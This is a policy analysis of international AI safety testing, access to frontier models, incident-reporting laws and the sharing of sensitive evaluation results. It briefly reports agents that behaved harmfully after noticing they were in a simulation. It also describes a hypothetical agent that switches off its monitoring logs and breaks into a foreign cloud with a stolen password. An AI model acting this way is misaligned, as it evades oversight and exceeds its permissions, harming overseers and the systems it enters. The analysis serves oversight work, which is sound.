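The NAAIMES test of July 2025 is a good example of how a test runs because *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly every step. The members wanted to know how safely AI agents behave when a user asks them to commit fraud or trusts them with private information. An agent is an AI system that plans its own steps and uses tools, such as email or a file reader, to carry out a task.

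The team assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and prepared 132 simulated tools. Many of the tasks had been written for chatbots, so the team turned questions of the form "how can I do this" into instructions to do it. To pass, an agent had to refuse if the user asked for something malicious. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, the agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the job. If the request was ambiguous, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name, the agent could pass by asking which one.

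Singapore ran the tasks and recorded each agent's whole path, including its stated reasoning, every use of a tool and the final answer. Two other AI models graded the recordings. People graded them too, without seeing the models' grades, and their verdicts counted. The results are simple fractions:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passed ÷ all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which people and the grading model disagreed ÷ all tasks that people could grade

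One of the two agents passed 46% of tasks on average. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks per language, chance would typically shift such a score by about four percentage points. A two-point difference between languages is about three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

### The 2024 pilot: one model and three scores

The first joint test was deliberately easy, and its aim was to find out whether the institutes could agree. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the network's name at the time), acknowledges that models had probably already mastered two of the benchmarks, though this hardly mattered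 for a test of agreement.

At first they could not. All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers. They showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
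| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so chance would normally shift a score by less than a point. Singapore's first result was 4.9 points below the British one and 6.5 below the American, even though Singapore and the United States had used the same worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and a program can mark a correct answer wrong if it doesn't recognise the format. The teams also allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning, and a model that runs out of space may never reach its answer.

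The institutes could not have learned any of this from the scores alone, because a result of 89.9% could also have come from a compressed or older copy of the model, or from different hardware. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 92%. Singapore would have reported that the model was exempt, and the other two that it was not. If Singapore's code had belonged to a contractor who would not release it, or if its institute had employed nobody able to read the others' code, the dispute would have remained unresolved, and each side could have suspected the other of dishonesty.

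The gaps on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause, which was how each country prompted the model. This benchmark asks questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer, to see whether the model makes one up. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). Singapore gave the model basic instructions and four examples, while Britain gave the same kind of instructions and no examples. The United States also gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions. Its score was 9.4 points higher than Britain's.

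The scores differed because the two methods measure slightly different things, not because of a bug. The British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to the best the model can do. For dangerous abilities the American figure matters more, because a criminal will refine instructions too. The institutes handled the difference by reporting a range of scores, with the method used for each. To produce a single number, a regime would have to settle in advance how hard testers should try to get the best result from the model.

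The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had supplied all the examples of reasoning in English, which may have hurt the model's performance in other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The February 2025 language test

The second test followed up on that. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members translated or checked questions in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and put them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The questions tested the models' safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around those safeguards. Singapore ran all the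 tests, an AI model graded the answers, and each member then had people check the grades in the languages it knew.

The automatic grades looked broadly similar across languages, apart from some outliers in areas such as privacy. Human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially those with less text for training AI, such as Telugu and Farsi. Without the reviewers, the network would have published a reassuring result that was partly wrong. But even reviewers working in the same language interpreted the grading rules differently, and some languages had few people to cross-check the work.

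In a separate part led by Britain, the members tested Mistral Large on Cybench, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 cybersecurity questions from a French set, with ten attempts at each. This time they agreed on instructions and software beforehand, using a British tool called Inspect. They found that this sped up the review and spared them from reconciling their results afterwards, which they had to do in the pilot.

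### The July 2025 agent test

In the fraud and privacy part of the two-part third test, the larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed between 14% and 35%. The best results in the previous exercise, which tested chatbots, were around 99%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents are harder to make safe, but they are cautious because the two exercises also used different models and questions.

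The low pass rates also reflect both dangerous behavior and failures that posed no danger, such as refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A government therefore couldn't take "46%" as the share of cases in which an agent is safe. It also couldn't assume that a more competent agent would be safer, since that agent might complete more of the frauds.

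The two AI graders did poorly, disagreeing with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, usually because they were too lenient. For example, they classified a task that told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In a few cases, the agents also remarked that they were in a simulation and did something harmful while warning against it in real life, which makes it hard to know what they would do outside a simulation.

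In the second part, on hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on Cybench and another benchmark, changing one setting at a time. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit made almost no difference, while making the output more random hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but a tester who didn't read the records might conclude that a model could not hack without knowing that the equipment had been faulty.

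The table shows what each member contributed to the three tests.

| Member | 2024 pilot | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran tests | Co-led; ran tests in all ten languages | Led and ran fraud and privacy part |
| United Kingdom | Ran tests | Ran hacking tests | Led hacking part and ran tests |
| United States | Ran tests, including 14 languages | Helped analyse hacking results | Not named among participants |
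| Japan | Input | Co-led; reran tests in Japanese | Translated, graded, checked English grades |
| Australia | Input | Reran tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests; translated, graded |
| France | Input | Supplied hacking questions | Supplied tasks; tried other grading instructions |
| South Korea | Input | Translated hacking questions | Translated, graded; varied model size and randomness |
| European Union | Input | Helped analyse hacking results | Ran hacking tests |
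| Canada | Input | Reviewed answers | Translated, graded; read hacking records |
| Kenya | Input | Reviewed answers | Wrote 10 fraud tasks; translated, graded; read hacking records |

Kenya's ten tasks, which included phishing and impersonation, made up about an eighth of the fraud questions. A modest institute can also take part by drawing on outside experts. Australia drew its experts from five outside organisations, including the national science agency's data laboratory, a university institute and small security firms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

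### What the institutes have agreed on

In February 2026, the members turned these lessons into shared principles, which are set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should say what a test is for before they design it, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the records for faults and state how uncertain the results are. Each test should have its own report, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Testers should also consider different languages and cultures.

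Most of this would have prevented trouble in the earlier tests. If the three institutes in the pilot had first agreed whether to measure best or ordinary performance, their SQuAD2.0 scores would probably have been closer. But the members left some large questions open, including how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it, how flexible a standard report should be, and how much to reveal about dangerous abilities.

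In July 2026 they completed their first best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. It covers how to choose goals and benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and run tests and keep logs. It is for independent testers, and no government has to follow it.

The French institute published separate advice for testers who are short of time, money, access or expertise. The advice is to work out first which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. Testers should then begin with a light test, test more thoroughly only if it finds something, and be open about the limits. A small institute deciding whether to warn its banks about a new model might start with 20 fraud tasks in the local language. If the model helps with several,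 a fuller test is worth the money. If it refuses all 20, the institute can reasonably stop, but it should say that a model that complied one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 20.

None of these principles sets the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. China is outside the network, had no part in writing the principles, and may be wary of the network's members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an American government notice, lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. Beijing would have good reason to want its own people to run the code before accepting a result from this group.

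### Who gets to test the leading models

The three joint tests relied heavily on models that anyone could download. To test the strongest models, a foreign institute needs consent from the developer and, as events in autumn 2026 showed, from the developer's government.

Leading developers had let the British institute test models before release since its founding in 2023, but always voluntarily. In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does cite outside testing by METR, an independent research group, of whether the model could speed up AI research.

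*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026).

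On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented this as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute has since published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled but does not state whether the institute had the model before release.

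| Model | Access for the British institute |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld pending American tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release, with hacking filters off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | With hacking safeguards off; timing unclear |

Britain is a close ally of the United States and, according to Bloomberg, has the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If it can lose access to models through a request that was not a legal order, Kenya or Singapore can hardly count on having any. American law does not guarantee access for the American government either. In August the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it is voluntary for companies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A treaty could require each member to let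 other members' institutes test its companies' models, but the member would first need the power to compel those companies.

The terms on which testers get access matter as much as access itself. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of testing organisations, proposes minimum terms for testers who work inside AI companies. Testers would have the same access as a company's own highly trusted staff, control what they write, and be protected from lawsuits or loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. Companies could black out trade secrets and dangerous details, but only for a limited time. Companies should also admit several testing organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

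Because the companies do not pay them, government institutes easily meet some of these conditions, but they may do worse on others. A ministry that hopes to attract a developer's next data centre has its own conflict of interest, and a company's home government will be especially reluctant to give a foreign institute the access a trusted employee has.

### Should most states rely on other people's results?

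Given these obstacles, many governments might reasonably prefer to read what the large institutes publish and spend their money elsewhere. Thirty tests of the same model would mostly repeat each other. Good testers are scarce, and if every state hired two, the best institutes would have fewer. Each additional institute that holds an unfiltered model also adds a place from which the model could escape or be stolen.

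Depending fully on other states' tests has drawbacks too. If every member had relied on British tests in September, a decision in Washington would have made them all lose their independent view of Mythos 5.1 at once. The large institutes also can't easily supply every kind of test. Their AI graders were less reliable in Kiswahili than in most other languages tested, so a Kenyan government needs Kiswahili speakers to read what an agent did to find out whether it will defraud Kenyans.

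Checking someone else's test also takes far fewer resources than running one. In the pilot, Singapore's program first marked about 133 of the 1,319 mathematics answers wrong. After debugging, the number fell to about 50, so at least 83 verdicts had changed. A person who read five of those 133 answers, picked at random, would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one affected by the fault. That check takes an afternoon and no AI chips, but the checker needs to see the answers, not just the score.

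States can also test downloadable models without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A small institute could therefore test downloadable models to learn roughly what closed models could do half a year before. The results would come too late to warn of a dangerous release, and the finding covers only hacking, but the testing would keep staff in practice and give them results to compare with other states' reports.

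Most states can therefore leave the full testing of new frontier models to a few institutes, provided they employ two or three people who can read code and test records, rerun a sample of the tests, and run tests in the state's own languages. Without such staff, a government would have no more reason to accept another state's result than to reject it. The regime would have to give these staff the test records as well as the scores, which is harder when the records explain how to build a weapon or break into a network.

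## Reporting incidents and passing on warnings

Some failures will appear only after testing ends and people start using a model. Other governments can learn from an incident report what a model has done, rather than what it might do. The warning passes from the company that notices the incident to its national authority, then to other states, and finally to whoever can act on it. Current AI laws cover little beyond the first step. The best evidence on the later steps comes from disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

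### What the company has to report

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds on Monday that an agent left running over the weekend has switched off part of the logging that monitors it and used a stolen password to enter a cloud provider's machines in another country. No one has been harmed. The company decides whether this is a reportable incident, and the legal definition gives it considerable discretion.

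The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

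Only the last category could cover the Monday event, and the company's lawyers could argue that one agent with one password has not made a catastrophe more likely. California's SB 53 uses the same four categories. Neither law would require an incident report if a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, although other governments would probably want to hear about that more than any other event.

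The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights.

| Rule | Deadline for the company | Who receives the report |
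|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after deciding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
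| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the country where the incident occurred |

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis for the California Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. A company that takes a month to notice a theft therefore still has 15 days to report it. New York's second trigger, reasonable belief, presumably exists to stop companies from postponing the deadline by never formally concluding that an incident occurred. But the text joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify which prevails.

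Both American laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That warning can go to any suitable authority, including the police. Neither law's reporting section requires the police to pass it on to the office that handles AI incidents, so the most urgent warnings could stay with officers who may not understand them.

The laws also cover few companies. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers under California's definition, xAI and OpenAI. More have probably met the definition since. In New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines for not reporting (up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation) apply only to large frontier developers.

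To meet even the 72-hour limit, a company needs someone on call who can stop the agent and preserve its logs, and a manager authorized to file a report before the lawyers have settled every question. New York requires large developers to name three contact people, which should help an official who needs to reach the company at night.

### What the report contains

California and New York ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later. These four things are enough to open a file, but in the Monday event the foreign cloud provider would not learn from them which accounts the agent used or whether the agent still has access.

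The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a much fuller common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, in eight groups:

- incident metadata, such as the title, description and date
- the type and severity of harm
- the people and environment affected
- the economic setting
- data and inputs
- the AI model
- the system's task and output
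- other information

If every country used these fields, researchers could compare a failure in Canada with one in Japan and notice when the same kind of model kept causing the same harm. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which has led to harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. The Monday event would be at least a hazard. States that reported hazards as well as incidents could exchange information about near misses.

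The framework is better suited to learning from incidents than to issuing emergency warnings. Engineers should not have to describe the economic setting before other countries hear about a stolen password. A first alert could cover only what happened, whether it is still going on, what others should look for and whom to call. Engineers could fill in the 29 fields over the following weeks.

### The national authority decides whether to tell anyone

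The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, are the closest precedent for the next step. They require a country to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

Officials ask four questions about an event. Is its impact on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, notification is required. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, even a single case is always notifiable.

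An AI regime could copy the method, but it would need to narrow the third question. People in dozens of countries use a popular model on the day of its release, so almost any fault in it could "spread", and any unusual event would then qualify. The question could instead be whether people or systems in another country need to act on the event. For the Monday event the answer is yes, because the cloud provider has to close the intrusion. A stolen model could go on the list of events that are always notifiable.

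Even a good set of questions produces disagreement. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Thomas Haustein and colleagues (2011) sent ten invented health events to the 193 offices that decide whether to notify the WHO, and about three-quarters replied. Typically, 82% of offices agreed with an expert panel on the events it considered notifiable, but only about half agreed on the others. Most offices therefore caught the serious cases but would also have sent many unnecessary warnings, which is the safer error if the recipients can handle them. However, the events were fictional, and the offices did not face the pressure that a trade minister might apply in a real case.

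The health regulations require each country to have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works perhaps 1,700 of them after leave and training, so staffing a single post around the clock takes at least five people. That would be most of the eight-person authority described earlier, which is why it relies on the cyber-security agency for night cover. The agency's desk needs clear criteria for waking the AI specialist, an encrypted line, a backup in case the main network is under attack, and an up-to-date list of contacts at developers and data centres. Unannounced test calls would show whether these arrangements work.

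### What the Paris signatories promised

The third commitment of the Paris Declaration, which nine states and nine companies signed in November, is the most detailed recent text on passing AI incident reports and warnings from one state to another. The appeal that the President of Finland published in September had asked for shared reporting of serious incidents but did not explain how it should work.

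The commitment published by the Government of the Netherlands opens firmly, with the signatories "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and calling rapid alert systems essential. The operative sentence is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, whether between companies, between governments, or between the two. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

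So there is no mechanism yet, and the signatories have not decided that they want one. They have set no deadline, named no body to receive alerts and defined no threshold for sending one. President Macron was more upbeat, saying that the participants had agreed on the need to share alerts more effectively after serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’ to Security* (2026).

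The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also notes that there are no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the Paris meeting, gives the reasoning behind this kind of criticism. It argues that companies and governments will end up neglecting, evading or ignoring voluntary principles, and calls for an AI counterpart to the IAEA that would set common red lines and check that developers respect them.

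The criticism is fair on alerts, because a signatory that kept quiet about a stolen model would not clearly have broken any promise. But the declaration does cover "precursor signals of serious harm", which include near misses that the California and New York laws mostly leave out. Governments can also agree on a classification without a treaty, and they would need that classification before any binding duty could work.

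### How promptly states have warned each other

A binding deadline does not guarantee a prompt warning, as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The WHO learned of them on 31 December from public sources, including a notice by the city's health commission. It asked the Chinese government for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Other countries needed the virus's genome to develop tests, but it did not become public until 11 January, about a week after Chinese laboratories had sequenced it.

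A state can also report late because it has not yet recognized the problem. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a child in Guinea in December 2013, and Guinea notified the WHO in March 2014. For most of that time, local doctors did not know they were dealing with Ebola.

Results from larger samples are mixed. Emily Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, reviewed the WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time until the public heard about it fell from 40 days to 19. Most of this period came before the present regulations took effect in 2007, so they can hardly explain all of the improvement. Benido Impouma and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response* that between 2017 and 2019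 countries in Africa became faster at detecting outbreaks but slower at notifying the WHO of them.

None of these figures is a compliance rate, because the 24-hour limit starts when a government finishes its own assessment, and outsiders rarely know when that was. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by starting the limit when the company's report reaches the national authority, since the start and end of the period would then both have a time-stamped record.

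The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent for incident reporting. States adopted it five months after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive contamination. Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify countries that the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also keep a contact point available around the clock.

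The convention sets no reporting deadline in hours, and a state can ignore it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Later analysis pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no country has accepted responsibility. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had happened because their stations detected it. Foreign monitoring stations would not detect the theft of an AI model, so other states would depend much more on the state where it took place to report it.

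### Six days or eighteen

Adopting the health timetable in an AI regime would add as much as three days to the time the company takes. This table assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Company's deadline | Company (days) | State assesses (days) | State notifies (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, imminent danger | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 72 hours, New York | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
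| 5 days, EU code, serious security breach | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 15 days, California | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The totals leave out the time before the company discovers the incident. If discovery took ten days, the New York total would be 16 days and the Californian one 28. In the United States, companies report to state government offices, which may forward reports to the federal government but do not have to, and face no deadline if they do. California's law names the federal government as a recipient, while the New York State Senate's text refers only to "other governmental entities".

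A federal law could remove that step, because both states let their offices accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own. For now, companies face two deadlines for the same event. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal framework.

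Six days is slow for some AI incidents. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, the model from the first joint test, in about 11 minutes. No reporting system can prevent that, but other states, if warned, could watch for the stolen model in their own data centres. Eighteen days would give the thief time to move the model, modify it and perhaps use it.

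Cutting the company's deadline from 15 days to three saves the most time, at 12 days, while halving the state's assessment saves one. But under the shorter deadline, the state's three days are half of the total, and the next improvement has to come from overlapping the steps. The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber-security already works this way for companies, which send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the national authority forwarded the early warning within another 24 hours, marked as unassessed, other states would have it within two days of the company noticing the incident.

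Forwarding such warnings also produces more false alarms. If 30 members each forwarded 20 a year, every contact point would receive 600, or nearly 12 a week. An existing night desk could handle that only if each alert were short and the sender withdrew it once it proved mistaken, because otherwise officials would soon stop reading them.

### How a warning comes back as advice

Someone then has to tell the recipients what to do. In health, after hearing a committee of experts, the WHO's director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency and issues non-binding recommendations. For COVID-19 this took until 30 January 2020, almost four weeks after China's first reply, although the WHO had sent its members the basic facts on 5 January.

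An AI regime should probably also share the facts of an incident separately from any formal judgment about it. In the Monday case, the developer knows within hours which password the agent used and which addresses it contacted. The national authority could pass these on at once so that foreign engineers could search their own logs for them. Judging whether companies everywhere should stop running this model unattended takes longer because it requires tests. No current body is responsible for making that judgment. NAAIMES has the expertise but no mandate to issue warnings, and the channel between the United States and China could carry an alert but has no known procedure for giving advice.

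Advice is only useful if the state receiving it can pass it on to the people who must act on it. A country with six large data centres needs to be able to telephone all six and have an engineer who can explain what to search for. It should then report what the sites found, even if they found nothing, because the sending state cannot otherwise tell whether the agent is still active somewhere. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot switch off other people's copies, so the advice would have to reach a far larger number of businesses and public bodies that run them.

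### Why states keep quiet

Governments often have good reasons of their own for not sending a warning. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, promptly and with excellent data. Within two days, Britain and other countries were cutting off flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. That response gave other health ministers a reason not to report the next variant. A state that admits its leading AI company has lost control of a model could likewise expect customers to leave and rivals to demand restrictions.

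Fear of blame is a second reason governments may delay reporting. A government that licensed, funded or praised the developer shares its embarrassment, and a report, like an inspection, may give a rival useful information. Officials can then cite uncertainty about the cause as a respectable excuse for waiting. In October 2026, a cyberattack defrosted refrigerators at about 700 French shops, but France didn't publicly accuse Iran until November, according to Open Magazine. That account doesn't suggest that AI was involved, but an AI incident could easily unfold in the same way, with obvious damage on the first day and weeks of argument over the cause.

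A simple calculation shows what rules can change. Let C be the cost to a state of admitting an incident, L the extra cost if others discover that it hid one, and p the chance that they do. A state that cares only about these costs will report if:

C ≤ p × (C + L)

If the harm from admitting an incident is C = 10 and the added penalty for concealing it is L = 5, it reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 67%. If the regime halves the harm from admitting, this threshold falls to 50%. If the regime also triples the penalty for concealment, to 15, the threshold falls to 25%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that protecting honest reporters and exposing dishonest ones work best together.

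To lower C, a regime can keep first reports confidential, as California's law does by exempting them from public-records requests. It can also state that a report is not an admission of fault. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have gone further by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA, although accidents and crimes are excluded. An AI version could protect companies that report near misses early, but not those that caused grave harm.

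Limits on retaliation are harder to enforce. Under the health regulations, a country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must explain its reasons within 48 hours of acting. This requirement did little to help South Africa. AI importers might accept a stricter rule, such as one that ends any restriction imposed because of a report after 30 days unless independent testers confirm the danger.

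To raise p, the regime needs sources other than the government concerned. The WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a state to confirm them, and countries must report risks they find outside their own borders. In AI, a cloud provider that noticed the intrusion could tell its own government, and the whistleblower channels promised in Paris could serve the same purpose. The health regulations also let a country discuss an unclear event with the WHO in confidence before deciding whether to make a formal notification. An AI authority that could consult in the same way on Monday afternoon would have less reason to wait for proof.

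## Protecting the information that states exchange

An incident report can do harm if it leaks. Suppose a developer tells its government how thieves copied a model, and the government tells 30 other governments. Anyone who obtains the report learns where the developer's defences failed. The government therefore has to consider whether each recipient needs to know and how well it keeps secrets.

Let B be the sender's benefit from telling another state, H the harm from a leak and p the chance that this state leaks. The sender gains from telling it if:

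B > p × H

Suppose the benefit of sharing a report is B = 2 and the harm from a leak is H = 100. A state with a 1% chance of leaking gets the report, because the expected harm is 1, which is less than the benefit. A state with a 5% chance does not, because the expected harm is 5. The second state may be just as friendly and willing to help, but goodwill does little to reduce the chance of a leak if its officials read foreign files on ordinary laptops. It would still receive a less sensitive report with H = 10, because the expected harm would be 0.5.

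The risk of a leak also grows with the number of states that hold a document. If 30 careful states each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 26%. Even rich governments are still working on their security. On 1 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described recent security changes to its tests of dangerous capabilities and the work that remained.

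Leaks can also make companies less willing to provide information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that companies may withhold information from an evaluation institute that shares their secrets too widely, unless the law requires them to provide it. Their government would then have less to share.

### Sorting information by the harm a leak would do

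The table suggests who should receive five kinds of information.

| Information | What a leak could do | Who should receive it | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public methods, such as test standards and incident definitions | Very little | Everyone | Full text and code |
| Company secrets, such as model weights and customer lists | Give a competitor the results of costly research | Testers and inspectors with a stated need | Read on site or processed in a sealed computer; others get the conclusion |
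| Chip locations | Help thieves, saboteurs or military planners | Inspectors and named officials in other states | Addresses and serial numbers; national totals for the public |
| Dangerous test results | Show people how to misuse a model | The developer and governments that can act on them | Full details; others get the severity and advice |
| Intelligence | Expose an informant or a satellite's abilities | A few cleared analysts | The finding and how certain it is, without the source |

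Thurnherr proposes two tests for what the British and American institutes should share with the network now called NAAIMES. The first is whether the information includes company property, and the second is whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases individually. The institutes would withhold the results of pre-release tests from the network until the model is released, and would not give it detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies at all. Thurnherr calls the scheme tentative. It is also based on the interests of two countries with frontier developers, and a country without any might set different limits.

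The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar scheme for tests of models' biological knowledge. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make headline findings public and give detailed methods to trusted experts. Specific weaknesses would go only to those who can fix them or guard against them, until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, passes. A monitoring regime could use such time limits to release older information to more members. Time limits would work badly for downloadable models, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold.

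Chip locations are hard to protect because members need them to check one another. A cryptographic commitment might help. The state would turn each site's chip list, plus some random digits, into a short code and give the other members only the codes. If they later asked about a site, the state would have to produce its list and digits, and they could recompute the code to check that the list had not changed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes commitments for records of what chips computed, but the same mathematics would work for lists of chip locations.

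### Being open about methods and withholding the hazardous details

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) argues that openness should be the default in testing. It asks evaluators to disclose at least a test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The limits include the margin of error, which runs from about 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100.

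The institute would withhold questions that contain dangerous knowledge, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and a large part of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. Evaluators would explain how they built and checked a set of dangerous questions instead of sharing the questions themselves, perhaps with invented examples. Developers and trusted governments could receive more, and the institute suggests sharing jailbreaks with NAAIMES members.

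This rule is sensible for the public, but it leaves a problem between states. China is outside NAAIMES, so its officials might get only the public version of a worrying result about a Chinese model, without the code and output they would need to check it.

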